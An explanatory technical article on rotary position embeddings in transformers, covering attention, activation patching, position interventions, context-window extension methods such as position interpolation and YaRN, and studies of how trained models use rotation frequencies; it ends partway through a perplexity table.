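# Rotary position embeddings and position interventions in transformer interpretability

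## Attention, hidden states and activation patching

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, information about word order. It rotates some of the network's internal vectors by an angle that depends on each word's position in the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, also use RoPE for experiments called position interventions. They change the angle so that a word appears to be somewhere else in the text, then check whether the model's answer changes.

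A short prompt can introduce the parts of a transformer that these experiments involve: "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. Where does Bob live?" It shortens an example that *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses to study how a model tracks which fact belongs to which person.

### One prompt through a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The details vary. In *GPT-2*, an early OpenAI model, a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space are different tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation. For simplicity, each word and punctuation mark here counts as one token. The prompt then has 15 tokens, numbered from 0 ("Alice") to 14 (the final question mark), with "France" at 3 and "Thailand" at 8. This number is the token's sequence index.

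For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The two occurrences of "Bob" have the same embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's hidden state, the vector that the model carries for that token from layer to layer. In the smallest GPT-2 a hidden state has 768 numbers and there are 12 layers. Each layer makes two additions to it, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write as

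$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network. Because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, much of the literature calls the running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward network works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any information about Thailand in the hidden state of the final question mark got there through attention.

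Attention works with three vectors, which the model computes from each hidden state by multiplying it with three learned matrices. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, named them the query, the key and the value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key (multiply the matching entries, add up the results) gives a score:

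$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

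$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose the question mark can attend to only three tokens, with invented scores of 2 for "Thailand", 1 for "France" and 0 for "Alice". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and two thirds of the output comes from the value of "Thailand". Queries and keys determine how much each token contributes, while values determine what information it contributes. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate functional units. The distinction matters here because RoPE acts on queries and keys but not on values.

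A layer computes attention several times in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own matrices. The layer multiplies each head's output by one more matrix and adds the result to the hidden state. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, each with queries of 64 entries. One head may attend mostly to the preceding token, while another attends to an earlier occurrence of the same word.

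The condition $j \le i$ in the sums is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. They used the mask in the decoder half of their network, and most current language models consist only of a decoder. As a result, the hidden state of "France" depends only on "Alice lives in France" and would be the same if Bob lived in Peru instead of Thailand. The hidden state of "Thailand" can contain information from all of Alice's sentence.

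After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by one more matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If the model has solved the problem, "Thailand" gets a higher logit than "France".

This could happen in more than one way. An early head might copy "Bob" into the hidden state of "Thailand", so that a later query about Bob matches a key there. Or a head might use the fact that "Thailand" comes three tokens after "Bob". Both produce the same output, so telling them apart requires experiments on the model's internals.

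### Where word order enters

The formula for the attention score does not include token positions. Without the mask, every token could attend to every other. The prompt and "Bob lives in France. Alice lives in Thailand. Where does Bob live?" contain exactly the same tokens in a different order. The question mark would therefore have the same keys and values available in both, and so the same attention weights and output. This is true of every other token too, so the second layer would start from the same hidden states in a different order, and the same would happen at each later layer. The model would give the same answer to both prompts, even though their correct answers differ.

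Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give the proof in a line. Let the rows of $X$ be the hidden states, $A$ the table of scores, and $P$ a matrix that reorders rows. Attention on the reordered input gives

$$P\,\mathrm{softmax}(A)\,P^{\top} P X W_V = P\,\mathrm{softmax}(A)\,X W_V$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. Reordering the input reorders the output and does nothing else, a property known as permutation equivariance. In the words of *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), attention of this kind is "a set function rather than a sequence function". The proof fails once there is a causal mask, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) showed, and models trained with a mask and no position encoding at all do store position information (*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, 2025).

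Most models nevertheless get explicit position information, and designers have put it in one of two places. GPT-2 adds it to the input. The model has a table of 1,024 position vectors, and the first hidden state of token $i$ is the sum $e_i + p_i$ of its embedding and the vector for its position. Vaswani and colleagues did the same with fixed vectors made of sines and cosines, and found that learned ones performed almost identically. Writing $M$ for the product of the query and key matrices, the first layer's score then has four parts, apart from the scaling:

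$$(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^{\top} = e_i M e_j^{\top} + e_i M p_j^{\top} + p_i M e_j^{\top} + p_i M p_j^{\top}$$

The first part compares content with content, the last compares position with position, and the middle two mix them. The position vector also enters the value, and through it the hidden states of other tokens. Dufter and colleagues point out that position information added at the input directly affects only the first layer, and that higher layers get it only in the form that remains in the hidden states.

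Position experiments are awkward in GPT-2 because the same vector carries both the word and its position. Hugging Face's implementation accepts altered position numbers, so a researcher can assign "Thailand" the vector for position 3. But this changes the vector that represents the word, which can affect everything computed from it. GPT-2 also has no separate position setting at individual layers, such as layer 7.

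The alternative is to leave the embeddings unchanged and introduce position when attention compares queries with keys. ALiBi, which *SeqPE* (2025) contrasts with added position vectors, works this way. So does RoPE, which rotates the query and the key before their dot product. According to Zhang and colleagues, modern language models typically use RoPE. It applies the rotation in every layer, and position affects the hidden states only indirectly, through the attention weights. A researcher can therefore change one token's position number in one layer without overwriting any hidden state. The number used in the rotation is the token's apparent position. It normally equals the sequence index, but the rotation can use a different number. The causal mask always uses the sequence index.

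RoPE also makes relative positions easier to express than GPT-2's scheme does. Dufter and colleagues compare "The cat chased the dog" with "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". The extra word changes the absolute position of every later word but hardly affects the meaning, which depends on the relative positions of "cat" and "dog". Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their sines and cosines would make relative positions easy to learn. But according to the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), attention has difficulty capturing relative patterns beyond simple nearness from added position vectors in general.

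### Activation patching

To find out what a particular hidden state contributes to an answer, researchers replace it and see what happens. This is activation patching, also known as causal tracing or interchange intervention. With the running example it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the target prompt, in which Bob lives in Thailand, and record the output.
2. Run it on a source prompt that is identical except that Bob lives in Peru, and save the internal vectors.
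3. Run the target prompt again, but replace one vector, such as the hidden state at index 8 after layer 5, with the saved vector from the same place in the source run.
4. Compare the outputs.

A common measure is the difference between two logits, here "Peru" minus "Thailand". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 is the unpatched target run and 1 is the source run. If the difference is −4 in the target run, +4 in the source run and +2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Real results fall between two extremes that Feng and Steinhardt describe. If the answer does not change at all, the replaced vectors play no causal role in the task. If the model answers in every respect as though it had been given the source prompt, the vectors contain all the information about the context.

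The direction of the replacement determines what a patching experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that putting a vector from the original (clean) prompt into a run on the altered (corrupted) prompt tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupted vector into a clean run tests whether the clean vector is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If an answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the answer, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, corrupting A alone does not break the answer. Something similar happens in trained models when an experimenter disables certain heads and backup heads compensate for part of the lost effect, about 70 per cent in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. A null result from corrupting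 one component is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part in the behaviour.

A positive result is also limited, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates vectors that depend on the landmark, but not the parts of the model that represent the sentence's language, since both prompts are in English.

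The method used to corrupt the prompt can also affect the results of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. One added random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other replaced those words with similar ones of the same token length. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing words. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use, though they call their evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing words gave the sharper result. Position interventions may have the same problem as noise, since they too can produce inputs to attention that never occurred in training.

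The experimenter must also choose whether to let a patch change the hidden states of later tokens. Replacing the hidden state of "France" in an early layer would ordinarily change those of "Bob" and "Thailand", because both can attend to "France". Feng and Steinhardt instead froze the hidden states of the other context tokens at their original values, so the patch could affect only the processing of the question. They wanted to isolate how the finished hidden states store information. Freezing does not show how the model built those states.

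### Why rewriting the prompt cannot isolate position

An ordinary source prompt with its words in a different order cannot isolate the effect of position, because any rewrite also changes something else. The table shows three attempts to change only the position of "Thailand", again with one token per word or punctuation mark.

| Prompt | Sequence index of "Thailand" | Distance to the final question mark | Order of mention | What else changes |
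|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6 | second country | |
| The two statements change places | 3 | 11 | first country | "Thailand" can no longer attend to Alice's sentence |
| "Today," added at the start | 10 | 6 | second country | every later token can attend to two new tokens |
| "It is raining." added before the question | 8 | 10 | second country | the question can attend to four new tokens |

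Exchanging the two statements changes the index, the distance, the order of mention and the context from which the model computes the hidden state of "Thailand". If the model then answers differently, any of these changes may be the cause. Adding words can vary index and distance separately, but it also gives the model more text to process.

The same difficulty affects a standard test sentence in the field, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list what different rewrites of it trace. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the correct name and its position, while swapping all the names changes the correct name but not its position. One could also change only the opening to "Mary and John", which keeps "Mary" correct and moves it to the front, but this changes its index, its order of mention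 and the words before it all at once. Instructions pose a related problem, since rewording one may change the task. *Weight Patching* (2026) mentions this risk, and its main analyses keep the input fixed and compare two models.

Feng and Steinhardt also kept the text fixed, but within a single model. All the models they studied use RoPE, so they could change only the position numbers used to compare queries with keys and leave every token and stored hidden state of the context unchanged.

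## How rotation encodes relative position

What a position intervention does to a model depends on how the rotation angle enters the attention score.

RoPE dates from 2021, and its designers started from a requirement. Let $f(q, m)$ be the vector that attention uses for a query $q$ at position $m$, and $f(k, n)$ the vector for a key $k$ at position $n$. Their dot product should depend on $q$, on $k$ and on the relative offset $m - n$, with no further dependence on where the two tokens stand:

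$$f(q, m) \cdot f(k, n) = g(q, k, m - n)$$

GPT-2's added position vectors do not guarantee the same dot product for every pair of positions the same distance apart. The dot product of the vectors for positions 10 and 7 can differ from the one for positions 110 and 107, and training has to make them similar if that is useful.

### One pair of coordinates

Suppose that $q$ and $k$ have only two entries each. Each is then an arrow in a plane, and their dot product is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose also that the encoding keeps the lengths and adds $\phi(m)$ to the angle of a vector at position $m$. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the angle between them then changes by $\phi(m) - \phi(n)$. This change can depend only on $m - n$, so it must be the same for positions 1 and 0 as for 2 and 1. So $\phi$ must grow by the same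 amount $\theta$, called the rotation frequency, with every token. This gives $\phi(m) = m\theta$, apart from a constant that cancels in the difference.

The encoding is therefore a rotation, which a matrix can carry out:

$$R(m) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation. Turning a vector forward by $n\theta$ and back by $m\theta$ is the same as turning it once by $(n - m)\theta$, so $R(m)^{\top} R(n) = R(n - m)$. The dot product of the rotated vectors is

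$$(R(m)q)^{\top}(R(n)k) = q^{\top} R(n - m)\, k = |q|\,|k| \cos\big(\phi_0 + (m - n)\theta\big)$$

where $\phi_0$ is the angle from key to query before any rotation. The positions $m$ and $n$ appear only through their difference.

For example, let $q = k = (1, 0)$, with the query at position 10, the key at position 7 and a frequency of 0.5 radians per token. The query turns by 5 radians and becomes $(0.284, -0.959)$. The key turns by 3.5 radians and becomes $(-0.936, -0.351)$. Their dot product is $-0.266 + 0.336 = 0.07$, which is $\cos 1.5$. If the key moves to position 9, the angle between the vectors shrinks to 0.5 radians and the dot product rises to 0.88. If both original positions increase by 100, the vectors turn by 55 and 53.5 radians and point in new directions, but they are still 1.5 radians apart, so their dot product is still 0.07.

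At 0.01 radians per token, the same move of the key from 7 to 9 changes the dot product only from 0.99955 to 0.99995.

The vectors in this example point the same way before rotation, so $\phi_0$ is zero and the score is highest when the offset is zero. If the unrotated query instead lies 1.5 radians behind the key, a rotation of 0.5 radians per token lines them up at an offset of 3, where the score is highest. Because position and content both enter the same cosine, a greater distance can raise or lower the score. RoPE's designers nevertheless expected scores to decay with distance, a claim that Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024).

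### Many pairs at different speeds

A real query has many more than two entries. RoPE divides its $d$ entries into $d/2$ pairs and rotates each pair at a frequency of its own. The full rotation matrix has the small rotations along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

$$R(m) = \begin{pmatrix} \rho(m\theta_0) & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & \rho(m\theta_{d/2-1}) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos a & -\sin a \\ \sin a & \cos a \end{pmatrix}$$

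Since no block mixes with another, the identity $R(m)^{\top} R(n) = R(n - m)$ holds for the whole matrix. The attention score is a sum with one cosine for each pair:

$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1} |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos\big(\phi_i + (m - n)\theta_i\big)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the two-entry pieces of the query and key, and $\phi_i$ is the angle between them before rotation. A pair contributes little at any distance if either piece has a small norm.

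The frequencies follow a fixed schedule that the model does not learn:

$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$$

The number $b$ is the base, 10,000 by default. The first pair turns by 1 radian per token and the last by roughly $1/b$. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, $d$ is 128, so there are 64 pairs, each turning about 13 per cent more slowly than the one before. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair by its wavelength, $2\pi/\theta_i$, which is the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn. With these settings, wavelengths range from 6.3 to about 54,000 tokens. The example's frequency of 0.01 is that of pair 32 (counting from 0), and its frequency of 0.5 is close to that of pair 5.

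The next table gives the dot product of the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ at several offsets.

| Relative offset | At 0.5 radians per token | At 0.01 radians per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| 100 | 0.965 | 0.540 |
| 314 | 0.997 | −1.000 |

The fast pair separates neighbouring tokens well, but it repeats every 12.6 tokens, so a key 25 tokens back scores almost the same as one at the query's own position. The slow pair hardly distinguishes offsets of 0 and 3 but clearly separates 0 from 314. A head can combine both kinds of pair, and its learned matrices determine how much each contributes to the score.

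Implementations differ in which entries they pair. The mathematics is usually written with an interleaved layout, which pairs neighbouring entries, 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Some code instead splits the vector into two halves and pairs entry 0 with entry $d/2$, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. According to Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Hugging Face's Transformers library typically uses the split layout, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses the interleaved one. Both work because the query and key matrices adapt to the layout during training. But an experimenter who rotates a key using the wrong layout mixes unrelated coordinates and gets a vector that corresponds to no position.

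### What is relative and what is not

With RoPE, the attention score for a given unrotated query and key depends on position only through their relative offset. The unrotated vectors usually differ from token to token, so two query-key pairs with the same offset can have very different scores. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found heads in which the unrotated queries and keys are nearly identical across tokens. In those heads, the offset accounts for almost all of the variation in scores.

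The guarantee does not extend to the attention weight. Because the weights must sum to 1, the weight on one token also depends on the scores of the others. In the earlier example with three visible tokens, "Thailand" had a score of 2 and a weight of 0.67. If a fourth visible token also has a score of 2, the weight on "Thailand" falls to 0.40, although its score and offset have not changed. Similarly, moving one key in a position intervention changes only that key's score, but it also changes the weights on all the other tokens.

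Hidden states can still depend on absolute position under RoPE. In the first layer, queries and keys come from the embeddings, which contain no position information, so the two occurrences of "Bob" have the same unrotated key. The attention score in that layer depends only on which two tokens are involved and how far apart they are. From the second layer on, each hidden state includes the output of earlier attention, which depended on which tokens came before and at what offsets, so the second "Bob" may have a different key from the first. Rotating this key to a new angle changes its apparent position in the current layer but doesn't change what earlier layers added to the hidden state.

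Adding 100 to the position number of every token, in every layer, leaves every offset unchanged, so the attention scores, attention weights, hidden states and final answer stay the same, apart from rounding errors. Putting 100 tokens in front of the prompt also adds 100 to each original token's position number, but the original tokens can now attend to the new ones, so their attention weights and hidden states can change.

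Relative scores can also help a model work out absolute positions. Peng and colleagues note that the first token of a text can serve as an anchor, since a later token's offset from it equals that token's index. Fast pairs repeat their angles, but a pair whose wavelength exceeds the longest training text has a unique angle for each offset, which the network could use to tell where a token is in the text. Peng and colleagues presume that this information is available but do not test whether models use it. *CoPE* (2026) counts 29 pairs, out of 64 in Llama-3-8B, that never complete a turn within the model's 8,192-token training window. With the default base of 10,000 instead of Llama 3's 500,000, there would be 14.

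Standard RoPE does not rotate values, so changing the apparent position of "Thailand" from 8 to 3 in some layer leaves its value in that layer unchanged. The edit can still change how strongly later tokens attend to "Thailand" there. *RoVE* (2026) proposes rotating the values as well. In such a model, the same edit would also change the information that attention passes on.

### Changing the frequencies for longer texts

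Attention scores that depend on relative position do not by themselves let a model handle texts of any length. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) shows this with LLaMA, which was trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. The model fails even when a question at position 3,000 concerns evidence at position 2,900, although an offset of 100 is common in training. On inputs well beyond the training limit, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, can exceed 1,000, similar to that of an untrained network.

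Their explanation starts from the sum of cosines. Some coefficients keep the sum small at all offsets up to 2,048 but let it grow enormously beyond them. They fitted such a sum, with $d = 128$, to random points, and the curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the training range but went beyond 8,000 outside it. Because this curve was constructed rather than measured in LLaMA, it shows only that the failure is possible. Such a failure would explain the lost evidence, though, because a single distant key with a huge score can take nearly all the attention weight from a key 100 tokens back.

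Chen and colleagues' remedy, position interpolation, extends a model from $L$ tokens to $L'$ by replacing position $m$ with $mL/L'$. In an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. The rotation formula works with fractional positions, so an experimenter can also give a token an apparent position of 7.5. The model needs some further training to adapt. After 1,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 6.77 on a collection of books when it could use the full length, compared with 7.20 for the original model at 2,048 tokens.

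Dividing all positions by $s = L'/L$ has the same effect as dividing every frequency by $s$. This keeps distant tokens at angles seen in training, but makes nearby tokens harder to tell apart. With $s = 4$, a pair that turned by 0.5 radians per token turns by 0.125. In the example with $q = k = (1, 0)$, the dot products at offsets 1 and 3 change from 0.88 and 0.07 to 0.99 and 0.93.

Later methods try to preserve the fast pairs. In 2023 a developer known as bloc97 proposed "NTK-aware" scaling on Reddit, named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn that suggests they have trouble with fine detail when their inputs lack high frequencies. The method leaves the positions alone and raises the base:

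$$b' = b \cdot s^{d/(d-2)}$$

The exponent makes the slowest pair turn exactly $s$ times more slowly and leaves the fastest pair unchanged. For $d = 128$ and $s = 4$, a base of 10,000 becomes about 40,900. The pairs in between slow down by less than a factor of $s$, so some still reach angles that did not occur in training. For example, pair 55 turns by at most 0.75 radians over 2,048 tokens in the original model, but 0.89 radians over 8,192 tokens after this change.

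Peng and colleagues also describe "NTK-by-parts", which sorts the pairs by how many turns they complete within the original training length. For LLaMA models, they recommend keeping the frequency of any pair with more than 32 turns, dividing it by $s$ for any pair with less than one turn, and blending the two rules for pairs in between. The table shows each method applied to a model with 64 pairs, a base of 10,000 and an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

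| Pair | Original (radians per token) | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.487 | 0.122 | 0.436 | 0.487 |
| 32 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | 0.0030 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 0.000029 | 0.000029 | 0.000029 |

YaRN combines NTK-by-parts with a change to the softmax. It multiplies both the rotated queries and the rotated keys by a constant, which is $0.1 \ln s + 1$ for LLaMA. With $s = 4$ the constant is 1.14, so the scores grow by a factor of 1.30 and attention concentrates more on the highest-scoring tokens.

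Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B's context window sixteenfold with each method, then tested each version on ordinary short tests. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, the original model scored 35.7 per cent. Position interpolation reduced this to 25.9, about what guessing would give. NTK-aware scaling reached 27.7, YaRN 30.0 and NTK-by-parts 32.7, so YaRN's extra adjustment did not help on this test. The comparison covers one small model and comes from YaRN's own developers, but the ranking fits the idea that slowing the fast pairs does damage.

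Developers can also choose a larger base. Code Llama, Meta's 2023 programming model, has a base of 1 million, and Llama 3 has 500,000. At 500,000, with $d = 128$, pair 32 turns by 0.0014 radians per token instead of 0.01, and the slowest pair would need about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives minimum bases for a given text length and describes them as necessary but not sufficient for stable behaviour. A high base alone may not be enough for a model to work beyond its training length. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) uses a standard model with a base of 500,000 as a baseline expected to fail beyond that length, and applies YaRN to extend it. YaRN remains in production use, and *RoVE* cites DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model, as an example.

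All of these methods preserve the identity $R(m)^{\top} R(n) = R(n - m)$, because queries and keys still rotate at the same frequencies as each other. YaRN's constant also preserves it, since it multiplies every score equally. The methods do change how much a given shift in position affects the score. Moving a key by two tokens rotates it much less in a model with position interpolation than in the original model. A researcher who recomputes a rotation therefore needs the frequencies and scaling constant that the model uses.

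The rotation frequencies may also differ between prompts. In dynamic scaling, the scaling factor is $s = \max(1, l/L)$, where $l is the current length of the text and $L$ is the training length. The frequencies keep their original values up to the training length and then change as the text grows. Past that length, a token at position 500 has a different angle in a 5,000-token text than in a 6,000-token text. Peng and colleagues warn that software that stores keys for reuse must store them before rotation, because every key's angle changes whenever $s$ does.

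## How trained models use the rotation

Moving a key to a different position noticeably changes a head's attention score only if the head relies on coordinate pairs that rotate noticeably over that distance. Heads differ greatly in which pairs they rely on, so the same position intervention can disable one head and leave another almost unchanged.

### Does attention decay with distance?

RoPE's designers expected scores to shrink as the relative offset grows. If every head behaved this way, moving a key away from the query would always reduce its score. Their argument rests on an upper bound, which the appendix of *CoMemo* (2025) derives. Treat the two entries of each pair as one complex number, and let $h_j$ be the query piece times the conjugate of the key piece. At offset $r$, the rotation multiplies $h_j$ by $e^{\mathrm{i}r\theta_j}$. Summation by parts then gives

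$$\Big|\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} h_j e^{\mathrm{i}r\theta_j}\Big| \le \Big(\max_j |h_{j+1}-h_j|\Big) \sum_{j=1}^{d/2} |S_j|, \qquad S_j = \sum_{l<j} e^{\mathrm{i}r\theta_l}$$

with $h_{d/2}$ set to zero. At offset zero, all the factors $e^{\mathrm{i}r\theta_l}$ equal 1 and the sums $S_j$ are as large as they can be. At greater offsets the factors point in different directions and partly cancel, so the bound tends to fall.

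If the query and key are identical before rotation and have the same length in every pair of dimensions, their score is proportional to the average cosine of the pairs' relative rotation angles. With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, that average falls from 1 at offset 0 to 0.67 at offset 10, 0.48 at offset 100 and 0.16 at offset 1,000.

But an upper bound only limits how large a score can be. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any non-zero query $q$ and any offset $r$, some key gets its highest score at exactly that offset. The key is $k = R(r)q$, which gives

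$$q^{\top}R(n-m)k = \sum_j |q_j|^2 \cos\big((m-n-r)\theta_j\big)$$

All the cosines equal 1 when $m - n = r$. With equal lengths and $r = 1{,}000$, the average cosine is 0.16 at offset 0, 0.67 at offset 990 and 1 at offset 1,000. Moving this key further away raises its score until it reaches offset 1,000.

They also consider queries and keys with random entries from a normal distribution. Rotating such a vector gives another with the same distribution, so the expected score is zero at every offset. In their plots, scores decay with offset for vectors of all ones but not for random vectors, even when the same random query and key appear at every position. Random vectors are no more realistic than identical ones, so this result shows only that RoPE does not impose decay, and a trained head can still learn it. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, Jonasson analysed a head whose attention covers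 the nearest few tokens and then drops quickly.

The original claim is still common. *Beyond Real* (2025) lists long-context decay as a property of RoPE, and *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) attributes it to the choice of frequencies. The claim holds for queries and keys that already point in the same direction, but it does not predict what happens to a moved key in an arbitrary head.

### Heads that attend to a fixed offset

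The same construction gives a head that always attends to the preceding token. Every query is the same vector $\psi$, and every key is $R(1)\psi$. The score is highest at offset 1, and increasing the norm of $\psi$ brings the attention weight there as close to 1 as desired. Without rotation, a single head cannot do this from the token embeddings alone. If a token occurs twice in a row, its two copies have the same key and get equal weights, so neither can exceed one half.

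Fast pairs suit such a head because they separate neighbouring tokens. Barbero and colleagues looked for this use of fast pairs in Gemma 7B, a Google model with 16 heads per layer and 128 pairs per head. They averaged the lengths of the query and key pieces over ten Shakespeare quotations, since the product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can add to the score. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 had unusually long pieces in the fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the preceding one.

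For seven tokens in head 8, they compared the scores with the highest possible for vectors of the same lengths. The preceding token scored between 14 and 35, which is 18 to 45 per cent of the maximum, so the head only approximates the ideal construction. This approximation is sufficient because the softmax turns differences in score into ratios of weight. The current token scored between −1.5 and 5.2, and even where the two scores were closest, the preceding token got about 40,000 times as much weight as the current token.

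Cheng and colleagues searched for fixed-offset heads more systematically. In a grid of attention weights with one row per query and one column per key, such a head produces a diagonal stripe, which they call a slash pattern. They counted a head if its weight at some offset averaged at least 0.1 over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. Gemma 7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had such heads, with offsets between 0 and 4.

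When they replaced the prompts with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average weight at the same offset, and many gained weight. Content therefore seems to matter little, which fits with each head's unrotated queries being nearly identical to one another, and likewise its keys. To measure that similarity, they stacked each head's unrotated queries into one matrix and its unrotated keys into another, and calculated how much of each matrix a single direction could account for. Averaged over each model's slash heads, that share exceeded 90 per cent for at least one of the two matrices.

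In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, they trace this similarity to the token embeddings, which share a large component. The query and key matrices of slash heads pick out that component. In Qwen, they attribute the similarity to large constant vectors that the model adds to its queries and keys.

They then tested which frequencies produce the stripe. They split Qwen's 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow thirds, and switched off the rotation in six pairs from one third at a time. They ran the same kind of test on the other two models. Removing fast rotations reduced the weight on the stripe most, and removing slow ones reduced it least. This agrees with the lengths in Gemma and is stronger evidence, because the test changes the computation rather than describing it.

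Some heads also have stripes at long range. Qwen has one at an offset of 937 tokens and another at 1,934. The average attention weights there are only around 0.001, roughly three times what uniform attention over all available tokens would produce. The stripes are still hard to reconcile with a general decay in attention with distance.

### Slow pairs and content

Fixed-offset heads are exceptions in Gemma 7B. In every layer, the query and key components in the slow pairs are the longest on average. The values, which RoPE does not rotate, lack this pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause. Barbero and colleagues argue that slow pairs are used mostly to compare content. A pair that turns by 0.0002 radians per token contributes nearly the same amount to the attention score whether a matching key is 3 tokens back or 300.

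One head in Gemma combines both uses. It attends to an apostrophe if that is the preceding token, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text, which acts as an attention sink. The apostrophe scores about 7 at offset 1, the opening marker about 2, and the remaining tokens from about 0 down to −12. Fast pairs detect that the apostrophe is next to the query. A single slow pair separates the opening marker from everything else, contributing 24.9 to the marker's score and −85.5 to the scores of ordinary tokens before scaling. This pair rotates only about a quarter turn over 8,000 tokens, so the separation holds at any distance within Gemma's normal range.

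In a long enough text, even a slow pair rotates far enough to disrupt matching by content. Barbero and colleagues prove this for a head with one frequency and propose leaving the slowest pairs unrotated. They trained models with Gemma's 2-billion-parameter architecture from scratch for 10,000 steps on 8,192-token texts, and measured perplexity on held-out text from Wikipedia and from FlanV2, a collection of instructions.

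| Rotation during training | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated did no harm and may have helped slightly, though the comparison has no error margins. On Wikipedia, leaving the fastest quarter unrotated also beat full rotation, so the results don't strongly separate the roles of fast and slow pairs. Because a model trained from scratch can adapt to whatever frequencies it has, the experiment shows that a model can do without slow rotations, but not whether a model trained with full rotation depends on them.

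Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, tested how trained models use the rotation by switching off rotations without further training. They first located what they call the frequency band, a slowly rotating pair of dimensions in which query or key vectors are unusually long for all tokens. They found one in every model they examined, including versions adapted to longer texts. In small models they trained themselves, the band appeared early in training and then stayed in place.

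The next table gives perplexity on passages of 4,096 tokens. The last column gives the angle through which the fastest pair in the slowest quarter rotates over a whole passage, calculated from each model's base.

| Model | Full rotation | Slowest 10% off | Slowest 25% off | Slowest 50% off | Angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 | 4.1 |
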